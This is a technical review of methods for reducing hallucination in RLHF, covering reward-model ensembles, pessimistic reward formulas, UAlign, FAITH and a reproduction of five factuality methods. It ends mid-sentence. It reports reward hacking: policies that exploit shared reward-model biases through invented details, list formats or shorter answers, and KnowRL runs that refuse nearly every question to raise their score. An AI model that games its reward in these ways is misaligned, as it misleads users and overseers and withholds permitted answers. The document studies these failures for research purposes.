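A reward model is usually a language model with a layer on top that outputs a single score. If it hasn't learned where a scientist was born, it can't distinguish the true birthplace from a false one, but it still outputs a score. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, traced that score to the "unfamiliar" examples in the reward model's training data, which depend on information it hasn't learned. The model can't easily learn to separate good from bad among these examples, so it learns a single score that fits them all reasonably well. If 80% of them are labelled 1 and the rest 0, the best single score is 0.8, and an invented birthplace will also get roughly 0.8.

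Kang and colleagues tested this by training reward models to mark answers as right (1) or wrong (0). Half of the familiar answers were right. The unfamiliar answers were all right in one training set and all wrong in the other. As the test questions became less familiar, the scores drifted towards 1 after training on the first set and towards 0 after training on the second, whether or not the answers were correct.

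Ordinary preference data can resemble the first training set. When an expert or a stronger model wrote the preferred answers, those answers pair high scores with details that the reward model can't verify. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists information made up "to pretend expertise" among the symptoms of optimising too hard against a reward model. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) assumes, rather than measures, that reward models often prefer polished falsehoods, and builds a mathematical account of hallucination on that assumption.

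Training magnifies such errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective to show that an error of size N in the reward becomes a factor of e^(N/β) in the policy. If a reward model overrates an answer by one point, the odds of the policy giving that answer rather than a correctly scored one are 2.7 times too high when β is 1, and about 22,000 times too high when β is 0.1.

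### How to build an ensemble

An ensemble is useful only if its members make different mistakes. The simplest way to vary the members is to change the random seed. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models from the same pretrained model on the same data. The seed changed only the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples.

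Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also varied the pretraining. They trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The accuracy of the 25 models on ordinary preference data had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 sampled answers was best.

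Few developers can afford to pretrain five models. UP-RLHF, a method from Zhai and colleagues, instead trains five LoRA adapters on a single frozen model, and each adapter produces a different reward model. Adapters trained this way tend to be alike, so UP-RLHF stacks their weight matrices and encourages the result to have a large nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) relative to the overall size of the weights. For two adapters that each consist of a single row, this ratio is 1 if both rows are (1, 0) and 1.41 if the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

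On Llama-2-7B, a single reward model with all its weights trained predicted 68.5% of human preferences correctly, a plain LoRA ensemble 71.0%, and the diverse one 72.0%. On a much smaller model, diversity did not improve accuracy, but it made disagreement more informative in a test on policies at different stages of training. Disagreement rose gradually in the diverse ensemble, whereas in the plain one it rose sharply early on and so barely distinguished good outputs from those of an overtrained policy.

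Some designs need less compute than several separate reward models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared model, which performed about as well as three separate reward models. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four designs: separate scoring layers, LoRA adapters, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and a Bayesian final layer. No design was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of design. Designs that keep the starting model frozen did much better when it had already been tuned as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence. It tested the designs' estimates against preference labels but did not train a policy on any of them.

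### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the members' scores r_1, …, r_K into one reward:

- mean: R = r̄
- worst case: R = min_i r_i
- variance penalty: R = r̄ − b·Var(r)

The table applies them to three invented answers about a scientist, with b = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and cautious | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
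| False, with an invented prize | 4.0, 2.5, 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| False, and convincing to all three | 3.5, 3.4, 3.6 | 3.50 | 3.4 | 3.50 |

The mean ranks the invented prize above the true answer because one reward model gave it 4.0. The worst case reverses the order, and so does the variance penalty for any b above about 0.08. Neither rule helps against the last answer. It has the same variance as the true answer, so no value of b ranks it below the true answer.

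Reward models can also disagree about true statements, so their disagreement is not evidence that a statement is false. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), ten reward models with identical training data and settings scored a correct answer to the question of who created Superman. Their scores varied widely, so a variance penalty would have lowered the reward for the correct answer.

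UP-RLHF uses the standard deviation instead of the variance and subtracts the average of all the standard deviations so far. Subtracting this average keeps rewards on a steady scale. It doesn't change which answer scores higher, because the average is the same for every answer at any moment.

The scores also need a common zero point. Preference data determine only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could add five points to every answer to that prompt and still predict the same choices. If one member's scores are all five points lower than the others', the worst-case score will nearly always be that member's, so the ensemble effectively becomes a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a term to the reward models' training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* describes this as a crucial step that developers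 often neglect.

### Gains against a simulated judge

The first systematic tests date from 2023 and used models that are small by today's standards. Coste and colleagues replaced human raters with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, which labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They trained reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a policy of 1.4 billion parameters against the small models. They used the large model's score to check whether the answers were really improving. When they optimised against a single small model, its score often kept rising while the large model's score fell, which researchers call overoptimisation. In half of the experiments, they flipped a random 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

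They first tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers (here up to 12,500) and keeps the one with the highest reward. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles' final score was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy (the paper's abstract gives 70%). With noisy labels, using the mean still led to overoptimisation, but using the worst case or the variance penalty did not.

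Under PPO, those two rules reduced overoptimisation, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. The variance penalty seems to have worked by limiting disagreement among the reward models. With noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. Four or five reward models were enough, and most reasonable values of b worked.

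The simulation probably overstates the benefit of ensembles. Random label flips don't bias the reward models in any particular direction, so models trained with different seeds may well make different errors. But a preference that human raters share, such as one for long answers, is in the data that every model learns from, so the models may all make the same error.

### Errors that every member shares

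Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and found smaller gains. In one test, reward models picked the best of several summaries of each Reddit post, and a larger reward model compared that summary with one from the original policy. The picked summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and 90% with five that differed in their pretraining. The rule for combining the models' scores mattered little, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

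During PPO training, the score from the larger model sometimes fell even as the training reward rose. This was most common with single reward models and rarest with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. Scoring with a separate language model that had not been trained on the reward models' preference data revealed more of these declines, so evaluators trained on that data can miss some of them.

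They then looked for patterns the policies had learned. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers used a list format. After training with the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. The ensemble did not prevent these changes because all its members scored them favourably.

Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad in the training data, but underestimate it for answers far from those data. Training can move the policy far from that boundary, to answers on which every member of the ensemble extrapolates in the same wrong way.

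Monteiro Paes and colleagues show mathematically that if the members' errors are independent and average out to zero, the gap in true reward between a policy trained on their mean and one trained on the true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of members. If the members share a bias, the policy converges just as reliably to the one that is best under the biased reward. Partly correlated errors also limit the benefit of averaging. Averaging five independent errors of equal size cuts the typical error to 45% of a single model's. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, five members cut it only to 77%, and adding more members never brings it below 71%.

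The study of unfamiliar examples suggests how reward models could come to share a bias towards invented detail. If five reward models learned from the same data, in which many details they can't verify come with high scores, they would all learn to score such details highly. They would give an invented birthplace similar high scores, so the variance penalty would be close to zero. Kang and colleagues trained single reward models and did not test this.

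### The pessimistic reward formula

The three rules started out as rules of thumb. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one expression. They treat the reward of an answer as a random quantity r with a probability distribution p. In an ensemble, each member's score has probability 1/K. They then imagine an adversary who may replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q but pays for the change:

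R = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p) }

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each score by e^(−r/β) and rescales, which shifts weight towards the low scores. Substituting this back gives the pessimistic reward:

R = −β·ln E_p[e^(−r/β)]

When the scores are close together compared with β, the formula reduces to the variance penalty. Write each score as r = r̄ + d, where d is its distance from the mean, and expand the exponential:

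E[e^(−r/β)] = e^(−r̄/β) · E[1 − d/β + d²/(2β²) − …] ≈ e^(−r̄/β) · (1 + Var(r)/(2β²))

The term in d disappears because the distances average to zero. Taking the logarithm, using ln(1 + z) ≈ z for small z, and multiplying by −β gives

R ≈ r̄ − Var(r)/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with b = 1/(2β), and it is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. As β grows, the penalty vanishes and only the mean remains. As β approaches zero, the full formula approaches the worst case, which is the lowest score. The table shows this for the answer with the invented prize, whose scores are 4.0, 2.5 and 0.1.

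| β | Full formula | Variance penalty, b = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | −10.70 |

At β = 0.1, the variance penalty puts the reward far below the lowest score that any member gave. This matters because Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β by default as in the KL penalty on the policy, where it is often small. Coste and colleagues' KL coefficient of 0.01 would make b 50, but they set b to 0.1 in one of their PPO experiments. Hahami and colleagues also allow a separate coefficient for pessimism, but suggest that a freely chosen b may be compensating for poorly calibrated reward models.

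They still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because the finer details of a distribution are hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71% with five members. Their paper contains no experiments.

The derivation also shows that the minus sign in front of the variance comes from the developer's choice to guard against the worst case. Averaging over the possible rewards in the usual Bayesian way instead gives β·ln E[e^(r/β)], whose expansion has a plus sign there, so uncertainty raises the reward. In either version, if every ensemble member scores an answer 3.5, the formula returns 3.5 for any β, whether or not the answer is true.

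Banerjee and colleagues use the variance differently. Instead of subtracting it from the reward, they use it to scale the KL term for each answer:

r̄(x,y) − σ²(x,y) · ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

where σ² is the variance of the members' scores. This is meant to hold the policy close to the reference model where the reward models disagree, and to let it move further where they agree. Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2 80 times with this method and 80 times with ordinary PPO, using ten reward models, and scored the results with a larger one. The share of runs that ended no better than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%. The average score was 0.34, against 0.31 for ordinary PPO, a difference within the noise. The method therefore made bad outcomes rarer without making the typical outcome clearly better.

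Scaling the KL term by σ² could make a shared error worse. In the example with three reward models, σ² is 2.58 for the invented prize and 0.007 for the falsehood that all three score highly. The KL term would restrain the policy almost 400 times less on the falsehood, which also has the higher reward.

### Evidence on false statements

Most of this research measures reward hacking in general. Coste, Zhai, Banerjee and their colleagues judged their policies mainly by another model's scores, which may reflect style or helpfulness as much as truth. In some further experiments, Banerjee and colleagues asked language models to rate the aesthetic value of a text. These results show that penalising disagreement can stop a policy from exploiting the quirks of one reward model, but not that it reduces hallucination.

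One of Eisenstein and colleagues' three tasks tested factuality. The policy summarised news articles, and reward models judged whether the article supported the summary. Ensembles brought only small improvements, and varying the reward models' pretraining made little difference. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers with every reward model and with the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models rewarded the same simple strategy of writing less. Policies trained on fact checks can also improve their scores by leaving things out, so an ensemble of factuality judges doesn't remove that shortcut.

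The most direct evidence comes from Kang and colleagues, who did not use an ensemble. They trained Llama-2-7B to write biographies and plot summaries, with a reward of +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. A claim with probability p of being true therefore earns 5p − 3 on average, so including it raises the expected reward only if p is above 60%. A claim with a 20% chance of being true should lose the policy two points on average, but if the reward model puts that chance at 80%, the policy gains one point for including it.

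They compared two reward models, both based on Llama-2-7B and trained on answers graded by FActScore. The standard model was trained on GPT-3.5's answers, which include true claims that are unfamiliar to Llama-2. The conservative model was trained on Llama-2's own answers. Llama-2 mostly gets the facts wrong when it writes about something unfamiliar, so nearly all the unfamiliar examples in its answers had low scores, and the conservative model learned to predict low scores for unfamiliar claims in general.

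On unfamiliar topics, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward, while the conservative one did not. After PPO, the two policies stated about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward model stated far fewer false ones at every level of familiarity. It also stated at least as many true facts as the model before PPO, and fewer false ones. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model before PPO invented a plot about a small yellow dog, while the conservatively trained policy wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

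The study is a limited test of factuality because Kang and colleagues used FActScore both to label the training answers and to score the results, and nobody checked the answers by hand. They used a learned reward model because running FActScore during training was too slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues at Meta have since cut a similar check to under five seconds per answer, which weakens the practical case for the learned model.

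A conservative reward model also protects against gaps in knowledge better than against learned errors. If Llama-2 consistently links a scientist with Lyon, a reward model built from Llama-2 may well treat the claim that the scientist was born there as familiar. It would then score the claim highly instead of giving it the low score meant for unfamiliar claims, even if the scientist was born in Grenoble.

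## UAlign and FAITH: correctness and semantic entropy in one reward

A gold answer can expose consistent errors that semantic entropy and ensembles of reward models miss. UAlign (December 2024) and FAITH (April 2026), two methods for short factual questions, combine gold answers with entropy. Both measure how often a model's sampled answers are correct and how much they disagree, and both use these measurements to train a reward model. UAlign supplies them to the reward model as inputs. FAITH also converts them into points that it adds to the reward.

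### How UAlign builds its reward

Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *UALIGN*, trained two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and NQ-Open (Google queries with short answers). The untrained model first answers each question ten times at a temperature of 0.2, with a different worked example in each prompt. A string-matching rule counts an answer as correct if it contains the gold answer or the gold answer contains it. This gives two scores for each question:

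c(x) = (number of correct answers) / 10

SE(x) = the discrete semantic entropy of the ten answers

The paper's "confidence", c, is accuracy against a gold answer, so it is a fact check. Suppose the model names Lyon as a scientist's birthplace six times, Grenoble three times and Dijon once. Then c is 0.6 if the scientist was born in Lyon and 0.3 if the scientist was born in Grenoble. Self-agreement is 0.6 and entropy is 0.90 nats in both cases.

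When none of the ten answers is correct, the question counts as unknown, and its training target becomes "Sorry, I don't know." The other questions keep their gold answers as targets.

A deployed model has no gold answers, so two small add-on models learn to predict c and SE from the question alone. A reward model then learns to classify an answer as right or wrong, given the question, the answer and both scores. Finally, PPO trains the policy, which also receives both scores in its prompt. The reward is

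r = RM(x, y, c, SE) − β·KL

UAlign gives its uncertainty scores to the reward model as inputs instead of subtracting entropy from the reward. The reward model can use them to judge two answers to the same question differently, so the scores don't have to cancel when those answers are compared.

Xue and colleagues froze the two predictors during PPO, reasoning that the KL penalty keeps the policy's knowledge close to what it was. Their measurements on TriviaQA broadly support this. Of 9,960 test questions, the number with c of at least 0.75 rose from 4,261 to 4,469, and the number with c below 0.25 fell from 2,404 to 2,116.

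The evaluation used two measures. Precision is the share of known questions that the model answers correctly. Truthfulness is the share of all questions that are either known and answered correctly or unknown and declined. A question counts as known if at least one of the sampled answers was correct. This rule is generous, because a model with a 10% chance of guessing right on each attempt has a 65% chance of getting at least one of ten right.

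### What entropy added to accuracy

The table shows precision and truthfulness for each combination of the two scores. The run with neither score is a baseline that Xue and colleagues call RL-PPO. The first two columns of results are averages over the test questions from the three training datasets. The last two are for LSQA, which the models did not train on. It has 1,025 questions about particular countries and cultures.

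| Scores used | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B, LSQA | Mistral-7B, LSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.70 / 41.72 | 68.11 / 39.45 | 72.18 / 48.43 | 74.49 / 49.67 |
| Entropy only | 67.45 / 41.01 | 65.52 / 38.83 | 74.25 / 52.06 | 73.15 / 47.06 |
| Accuracy only | 70.16 / 44.25 | 68.43 / 40.56 | 76.14 / 54.43 | 75.34 / 50.15 |
| Both | 70.72 / 43.71 | 69.83 / 41.79 | 79.56 / 55.88 | 76.29 / 52.89 |

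Two of the averages differ from the published ones, which do not match the paper's results for the individual datasets. The published averages are 68.03 for Llama's precision with neither score and 70.82 for Mistral's precision with both.

Most of the improvement came from accuracy. Removing it from the full method lowered Llama's precision by 3.3 points and its truthfulness by 2.7. Removing entropy lowered Llama's precision by 0.6 points and raised its truthfulness by 0.5. Changes of that size mean little, because the sampling error of the averaged truthfulness is about 0.6 points. Entropy helped Mistral more, adding 1.4 points of precision and 1.2 of truthfulness. It also raised all four LSQA scores when accuracy was already included. But without accuracy, entropy made six of the eight scores in the table worse than they were with neither accuracy nor entropy.

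Entropy can add information to accuracy because the two together show whether the correct answer is the model's most common one. Suppose four of ten samples are correct. If the other six all give the same wrong answer, the entropy is 0.67 nats and the correct answer is in the minority. If the other six are all different, the entropy is 1.75 nats and the correct answer is the most common. Xue and colleagues give a similar explanation, using an example in which only 40% of a model's samples give the correct answer, "The U.S.", but the wrong answers are scattered, so the model should give its most common answer instead of declining.

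Once accuracy is known, entropy shows only how scattered the wrong answers are. A reward model given only entropy can't distinguish ten correct answers from ten copies of the same wrong answer.

The reward models' own accuracy follows the same pattern. Averaged over the four test sets, Llama's reward model classified 74.7% of answers correctly with neither score, 74.6% with the entropy score alone, 78.8% with the accuracy score alone and 79.9% with both. For Mistral's, the figures were 73.8%, 74.4%, 77.8% and 79.2%, in the same order.

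These figures probably overstate how much the scores help the policy choose between answers. If c is 1, every sampled answer to the question is correct, and the reward model can classify them all from c alone. This improves its accuracy across questions, but training a policy depends on distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. The experiments also don't separate the effect of including the scores in the reward model from that of including them in the policy's prompt.

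### FAITH's four knowledge states

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, kept UAlign's two measurements but took six samples per question instead of ten. They then reduced the measurements to four "knowledge states", described in words. A model "has knowledge" if at least one sample is correct, and it is "honest" if the semantic entropy is zero. The reward is

R(x,y) = 1[y is correct] + R_uncertainty(state of x)

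where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives the value that Dong and colleagues assign to each state, and the total reward that follows for a wrong and a correct answer.

| State | Correct samples | Entropy | State value | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, honest | At least one | Zero | +2 | 2 | 3 |
| Knowledge, not honest | At least one | Above zero | +1 | 1 | 2 |
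| No knowledge, honest | None | Zero | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| No knowledge, not honest | None | Above zero | −2 | −2 | −1 |

The share of correct samples is enough to separate the first two rows, except where string matching and grouping by meaning disagree. If only some of the six samples are correct, they can't all mean the same thing, so the entropy can't be zero. Entropy adds information only when every sample is wrong, where it separates one repeated error from several different ones.

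Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to give the gold answer to a prompt containing the question and its state. A reward model then learns to predict the total reward, and PPO trains the policy against it. A separate estimator learns to predict the state from the question, so getting the state for a user's question requires no sampling or gold answer.

The last component, the corrector, runs after the policy has answered and does not affect the reward. It retrieves the three most relevant Wikipedia passages and passes them to another fine-tuned model, along with the question, the state and the policy's answer. That model writes the final answer.

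Dong and colleagues use a statistical test to justify sampling six answers. If a model that knows a fact states it correctly at least half the time, the chance of six wrong answers in a row is at most 1.6%. Six wrong answers are therefore reasonable evidence that the model doesn't know the fact. A single correct answer is weaker evidence that it does, since a model that is right only 10% of the time still has a 47% chance of getting at least one of six right.

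### Gains from fine-tuning, PPO and the corrector

The next table shows precision and truthfulness at each stage. The first two columns of results are averages over the test questions of TriviaQA, SciQ and NQ-Open. WebQuestions, which Dong and colleagues used only for testing, contains web queries from around 2013.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B, WebQuestions | Mistral-7B, WebQuestions |
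|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without scores | 61.46 / 38.18 | 63.74 / 37.23 | 66.46 / 31.18 | 52.24 / 34.33 |
| UAlign, fine-tuning only | 70.22 / 43.27 | 65.61 / 41.30 | 66.12 / 32.58 | 55.34 / 36.87 |
| UAlign | 70.72 / 43.71 | 69.83 / 41.79 | 66.88 / 33.01 | 56.47 / 37.02 |
| FAITH, fine-tuning only | 72.27 / 44.54 | 71.85 / 44.83 | 66.94 / 33.10 | 51.99 / 41.77 |
| FAITH with PPO | 73.74 / 45.34 | 72.43 / 45.19 | 67.31 / 33.75 | 55.48 / 38.65 |
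| FAITH with PPO and corrector | 74.31 / 46.09 | 72.22 / 45.34 | 67.99 / 34.03 | 58.04 / 40.43 |

The published averages for the complete system on Llama are 74.26 and 45.73. The table again gives a recalculated average wherever the published one differs by more than rounding from the average of the results for the separate datasets. Recalculating raises the corrector's contribution to truthfulness on Llama from 0.04 points to 0.75, about as much as PPO added.

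Most of the improvement came before any reward was used. On Llama, fine-tuning with the state in the prompt gave 10.8 points more precision than fine-tuning without it. PPO then added 1.5 points and the corrector 0.6. On Mistral, the three steps contributed 8.1, 0.6 and −0.2 points. UAlign's gain on Llama also came almost entirely from fine-tuning with the scores in the prompt. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know teaches it to guess. If the prompt marks questions about those facts, the model may learn to guess only when it sees the mark.

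Dong and colleagues argue that their reward works better than UAlign's simpler one, which depends only on whether the answer is correct. On Llama, PPO added 1.5 points of precision with their reward and 0.5 with UAlign's (their text gives 0.7). But on Mistral, it added 0.6 points with their reward and 4.2 with UAlign's, mostly from a large gain on NQ-Open. The two methods also started PPO from different fine-tuned models, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward.

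The results on WebQuestions are mixed too. PPO slightly improved both precision and truthfulness on Llama. On Mistral, it raised precision by 3.5 points but lowered truthfulness by 3.1.

The precision of the two methods is hard to compare for another reason. The UAlign results are identical to those published by Xue and colleagues, who counted a question as known if at least one of ten samples was correct. With six samples, fewer questions qualify, and those that do are easier on average. FAITH's higher precision may therefore come partly from a different set of questions.

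The corrector rarely changed whether an answer was right. On TriviaQA, 87% of such changes were from wrong to right. If the same share held for the known questions, its 1.2-point gain in precision would mean that it changed the outcome on fewer than 2% of them. In one successful correction, the policy had answered *North by Northwest* when asked which Bond film's title song Rita Coolidge sang. The retrieved passages described the soundtrack of *Octopussy*, and the corrector gave that title instead.

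In one failure, the question was which Grand Slam tournament Pete Sampras did not win in the 20th century. The policy correctly answered the French Open, but the passages described Sampras's defeat at Wimbledon in 1996, and the corrector changed the answer to Wimbledon. On SciQ, the corrector made at least as many harmful changes as helpful ones.

### Words instead of numbers

UAlign gives the two scores in the prompt as numbers, such as "Conf: 0.833". Dong and colleagues argue that a language model can't easily interpret such numbers as a description of what it knows. They expected words such as "knowledge" and "honesty" to be more useful because the model already has meanings for them.

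To test this, they compared the two methods after fine-tuning alone. When the states were written in words, Llama scored 2.05 points higher in precision and 1.27 higher in truthfulness, and Mistral scored 6.24 and 3.53 points higher. On WebQuestions, Llama improved by less than a point on both measures, while Mistral gained 4.9 points in truthfulness but lost 3.4 in precision.

Four states described in words worked better than two numerical scores in this comparison, but that doesn't show that the wording caused the gain. The states also contain less information than the scores and may be easier to predict. Testing the wording alone would have required comparing the descriptions with codes, such as 1 to 4, for the same four states.

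In another experiment, Dong and colleagues replaced the estimator with states calculated from six new samples for each test question. They present this as a slower and slightly better alternative. But they define the states by comparing the samples with the gold answer, so the prompt contained information that no user could supply. Even with this help, Llama gained only 1.4 points of precision and 0.8 of truthfulness before correction, and Mistral gained almost nothing. A better estimator would therefore be unlikely to improve the system much.

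### Why the uncertainty term cancels

FAITH calculates a question's state before training, so R_uncertainty adds the same number to the reward whichever answer the policy gives. In every row of the reward table, a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one. Like any other penalty that depends only on the question, the term cancels when two answers are compared, so the printed formula has the same optimal policy as a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

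Dong and colleagues explain the states at length in an appendix but do not discuss this problem. They acknowledge that the reward rests on rules of thumb without theoretical guarantees. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared the released code with Dong and colleagues' paper. They list differences such as shorter training and missing data for the corrector, but none in the reward formula, which is some evidence that the code uses the formula as printed. In their retest, PPO added 0.33 points of precision, compared with 1.20 in the published ablation.

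The term can still affect training until PPO's value model learns the average reward for each state, which should be easy because the state is in the prompt. Until then, the differences between states are mostly noise. If the four states were equally common, their values would have a variance of 2.5, while the variance of a correct-or-not score is at most 0.25. Answers to known questions would at first become more likely, and answers to unknown ones less likely, whether or not they were correct.

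A learned reward model creates a further problem. As Dong and colleagues describe it, this model trains on the six sampled answers to each question. In the first state all six are correct and earn 3 points. In the last two states all six are wrong and earn −1 or −2. Only the second state mixes right and wrong answers, so in the other three the reward model can predict the total from the state alone. If it learns this shortcut, it will score a correct answer to an unknown question as low as a wrong one, and PPO will receive no signal about correctness there either.

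The conference version of the paper lists the gold answer as an input to the reward model, which could let the model apply what it learned in the second state to the other three. However, the paper's PPO objective omits the gold answer. UAlign has a milder form of the problem, because all sampled answers to a question have the same label when c is 0 or 1.

### Confident errors in the "honest" state

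Suppose a scientist was born in Grenoble and the model answers Lyon in all six samples. No answer is correct and the entropy is zero, so FAITH labels the state "not have knowledge but honesty" and gives it a value of −1. If the model had answered Lyon four times and Dijon twice, the label would have been "not have knowledge and not honesty" and the value −2, so FAITH scores the confident error one point higher than the uncertain one.

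In this scheme, "honest" means that the model expresses one view consistently, whether or not it is true, which is close to everyday sincerity. But the order of the two values is hard to defend if the goal is to reduce hallucination, because a user who asks twice and gets Lyon and then Dijon has a reason to check, while one who gets Lyon both times does not.

The extra point does little direct harm because the state is frozen, so a policy that starts to repeat one wrong answer still gets −2. If a developer recalculated the states during training, the reward would rise to −1, which would encourage consistent errors on questions the model can't answer. On questions it sometimes answers correctly, the gold answer would still limit this effect. The reward would rise from 2 to 3 if the model settled on the right answer, and fall from 1 to −1 if it settled on a wrong one. A reward for self-agreement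 alone would favour both outcomes equally.

PPO is also unlikely to correct the false birthplace, because the policy never samples a better answer. Fine-tuning could teach the model the right city for this question, since the training target is always the gold answer, but learning that city doesn't help with similar errors on new questions.

FAITH's reward also doesn't encourage the model to decline, because "I don't know" doesn't match the gold answer and so earns the same as a false statement. The published results suggest that the trained models rarely or never declined the questions they couldn't answer. For Mistral on TriviaQA, truthfulness divided by precision is 69.6% at all three stages, which is what it would be if 69.6% of the questions were known and the model never declined an unknown one. Amatya and colleagues also found almost no refusals in their retest.

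The state values would matter if "I don't know" always earned 0, because they would then apply only to attempts at an answer and would no longer cancel. An attempt would earn at least 1 point on a known question. On an unknown question it would earn at most 0, and usually less, so the policy would do best to decline. Entropy would still not affect that decision, because declining would be best in both of the states without knowledge.

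## An independent reproduction of five factuality methods

Published gains in factuality are hard to compare, because each team chooses its own model, questions, judge and score. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported trying to reproduce five methods, first in setups close to the original ones and then on one model with one set of tests. They could not fully reproduce any method's results, and in the shared tests no method improved substantially on the starting model. They also measured how often the automatic fact check was wrong.

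### The five methods

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on its own biographies made it more factual than fine-tuning it on more accurate ones that a model had written with the help of retrieved documents. The FActScores were 37.9 and 35.7. The gap was wider with DPO. Training the model to prefer the document-assisted biographies to its own lowered the score to 23.5, while training it on only its own biographies, ranked by FActScore, raised it to 41.6. They argue that unfamiliar facts teach a model to state things it doesn't know. FLAME therefore uses the model's own answers as training targets when an instruction calls for facts, and adds preference pairs ranked by a fact check to the usual pairs ranked by helpfulness.

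In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) used KTO, which needs only a label of good or bad for each text instead of a pair to compare. They labelled both whole answers and single sentences, and counted a sentence as good only if Wikipedia supported every claim in it. Their score, F1@100, combines precision with a recall term that reaches its maximum at 100 claims. For the small model Gemma-2B, F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5, mostly because the answers got longer. The number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%.

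The other three methods, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH, score new answers during training. KnowRL checks the reasoning against a knowledge base. FactGRPO is Amatya and colleagues' name for Meta's reward for precision and relevance. FAITH is the only one of the five methods that uses an uncertainty estimate.

### Results in the original setups

The table compares the main published results with those of the retest.

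| Method | Measure | Published | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography FActScore, standard training → FLAME | 42.3 → 47.9 | 51.6 → 54.2 |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, released Llama-3 model | Change in F1@100 | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| FactAlign, retrained Gemma-2B | Change in F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
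| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH | Precision gained from PPO | +1.20 | +0.33 |

For FLAME, Amatya and colleagues retrained all the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model. Biographies from both FLAME and the standard model scored higher than in the original paper, but FLAME's advantage shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. A model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and no DPO scored 53.9, almost as high as FLAME. The retest did not support the claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness, although this test used substitute reward models and a newer judge because the original reward models are unreleased and the original judge is no longer available.

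FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims per answer than the model it started from, and 6% more supported ones. The retrained model got worse, but its training left out the method's general-purpose preference data. When Huang and Chen left out these data themselves, the score also fell slightly, and the model often repeated itself. The retest therefore confirms that FactAlign depends on the general data, but it does not show that the complete method fails.

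The reproduction confirmed KnowRL's published gain, but the measure used does not account for refusals. The released model declined 93% of 500 questions, compared with 10% before training. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, and its wrong answers from about 440 to 33. Its Accuracy-Engagement Distance, where lower is better, improved from 0.93 to 0.71, which is the score of a model that declines every question. Because the model had been wrong on nearly every question, refusing did reduce its false statements, but it did not make the model more knowledgeable.

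Four of the KnowRL training runs went further and ended with refusals to at least 97% of questions. The reward makes this outcome unsurprising. It gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. A model with probability p of being right therefore expects

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

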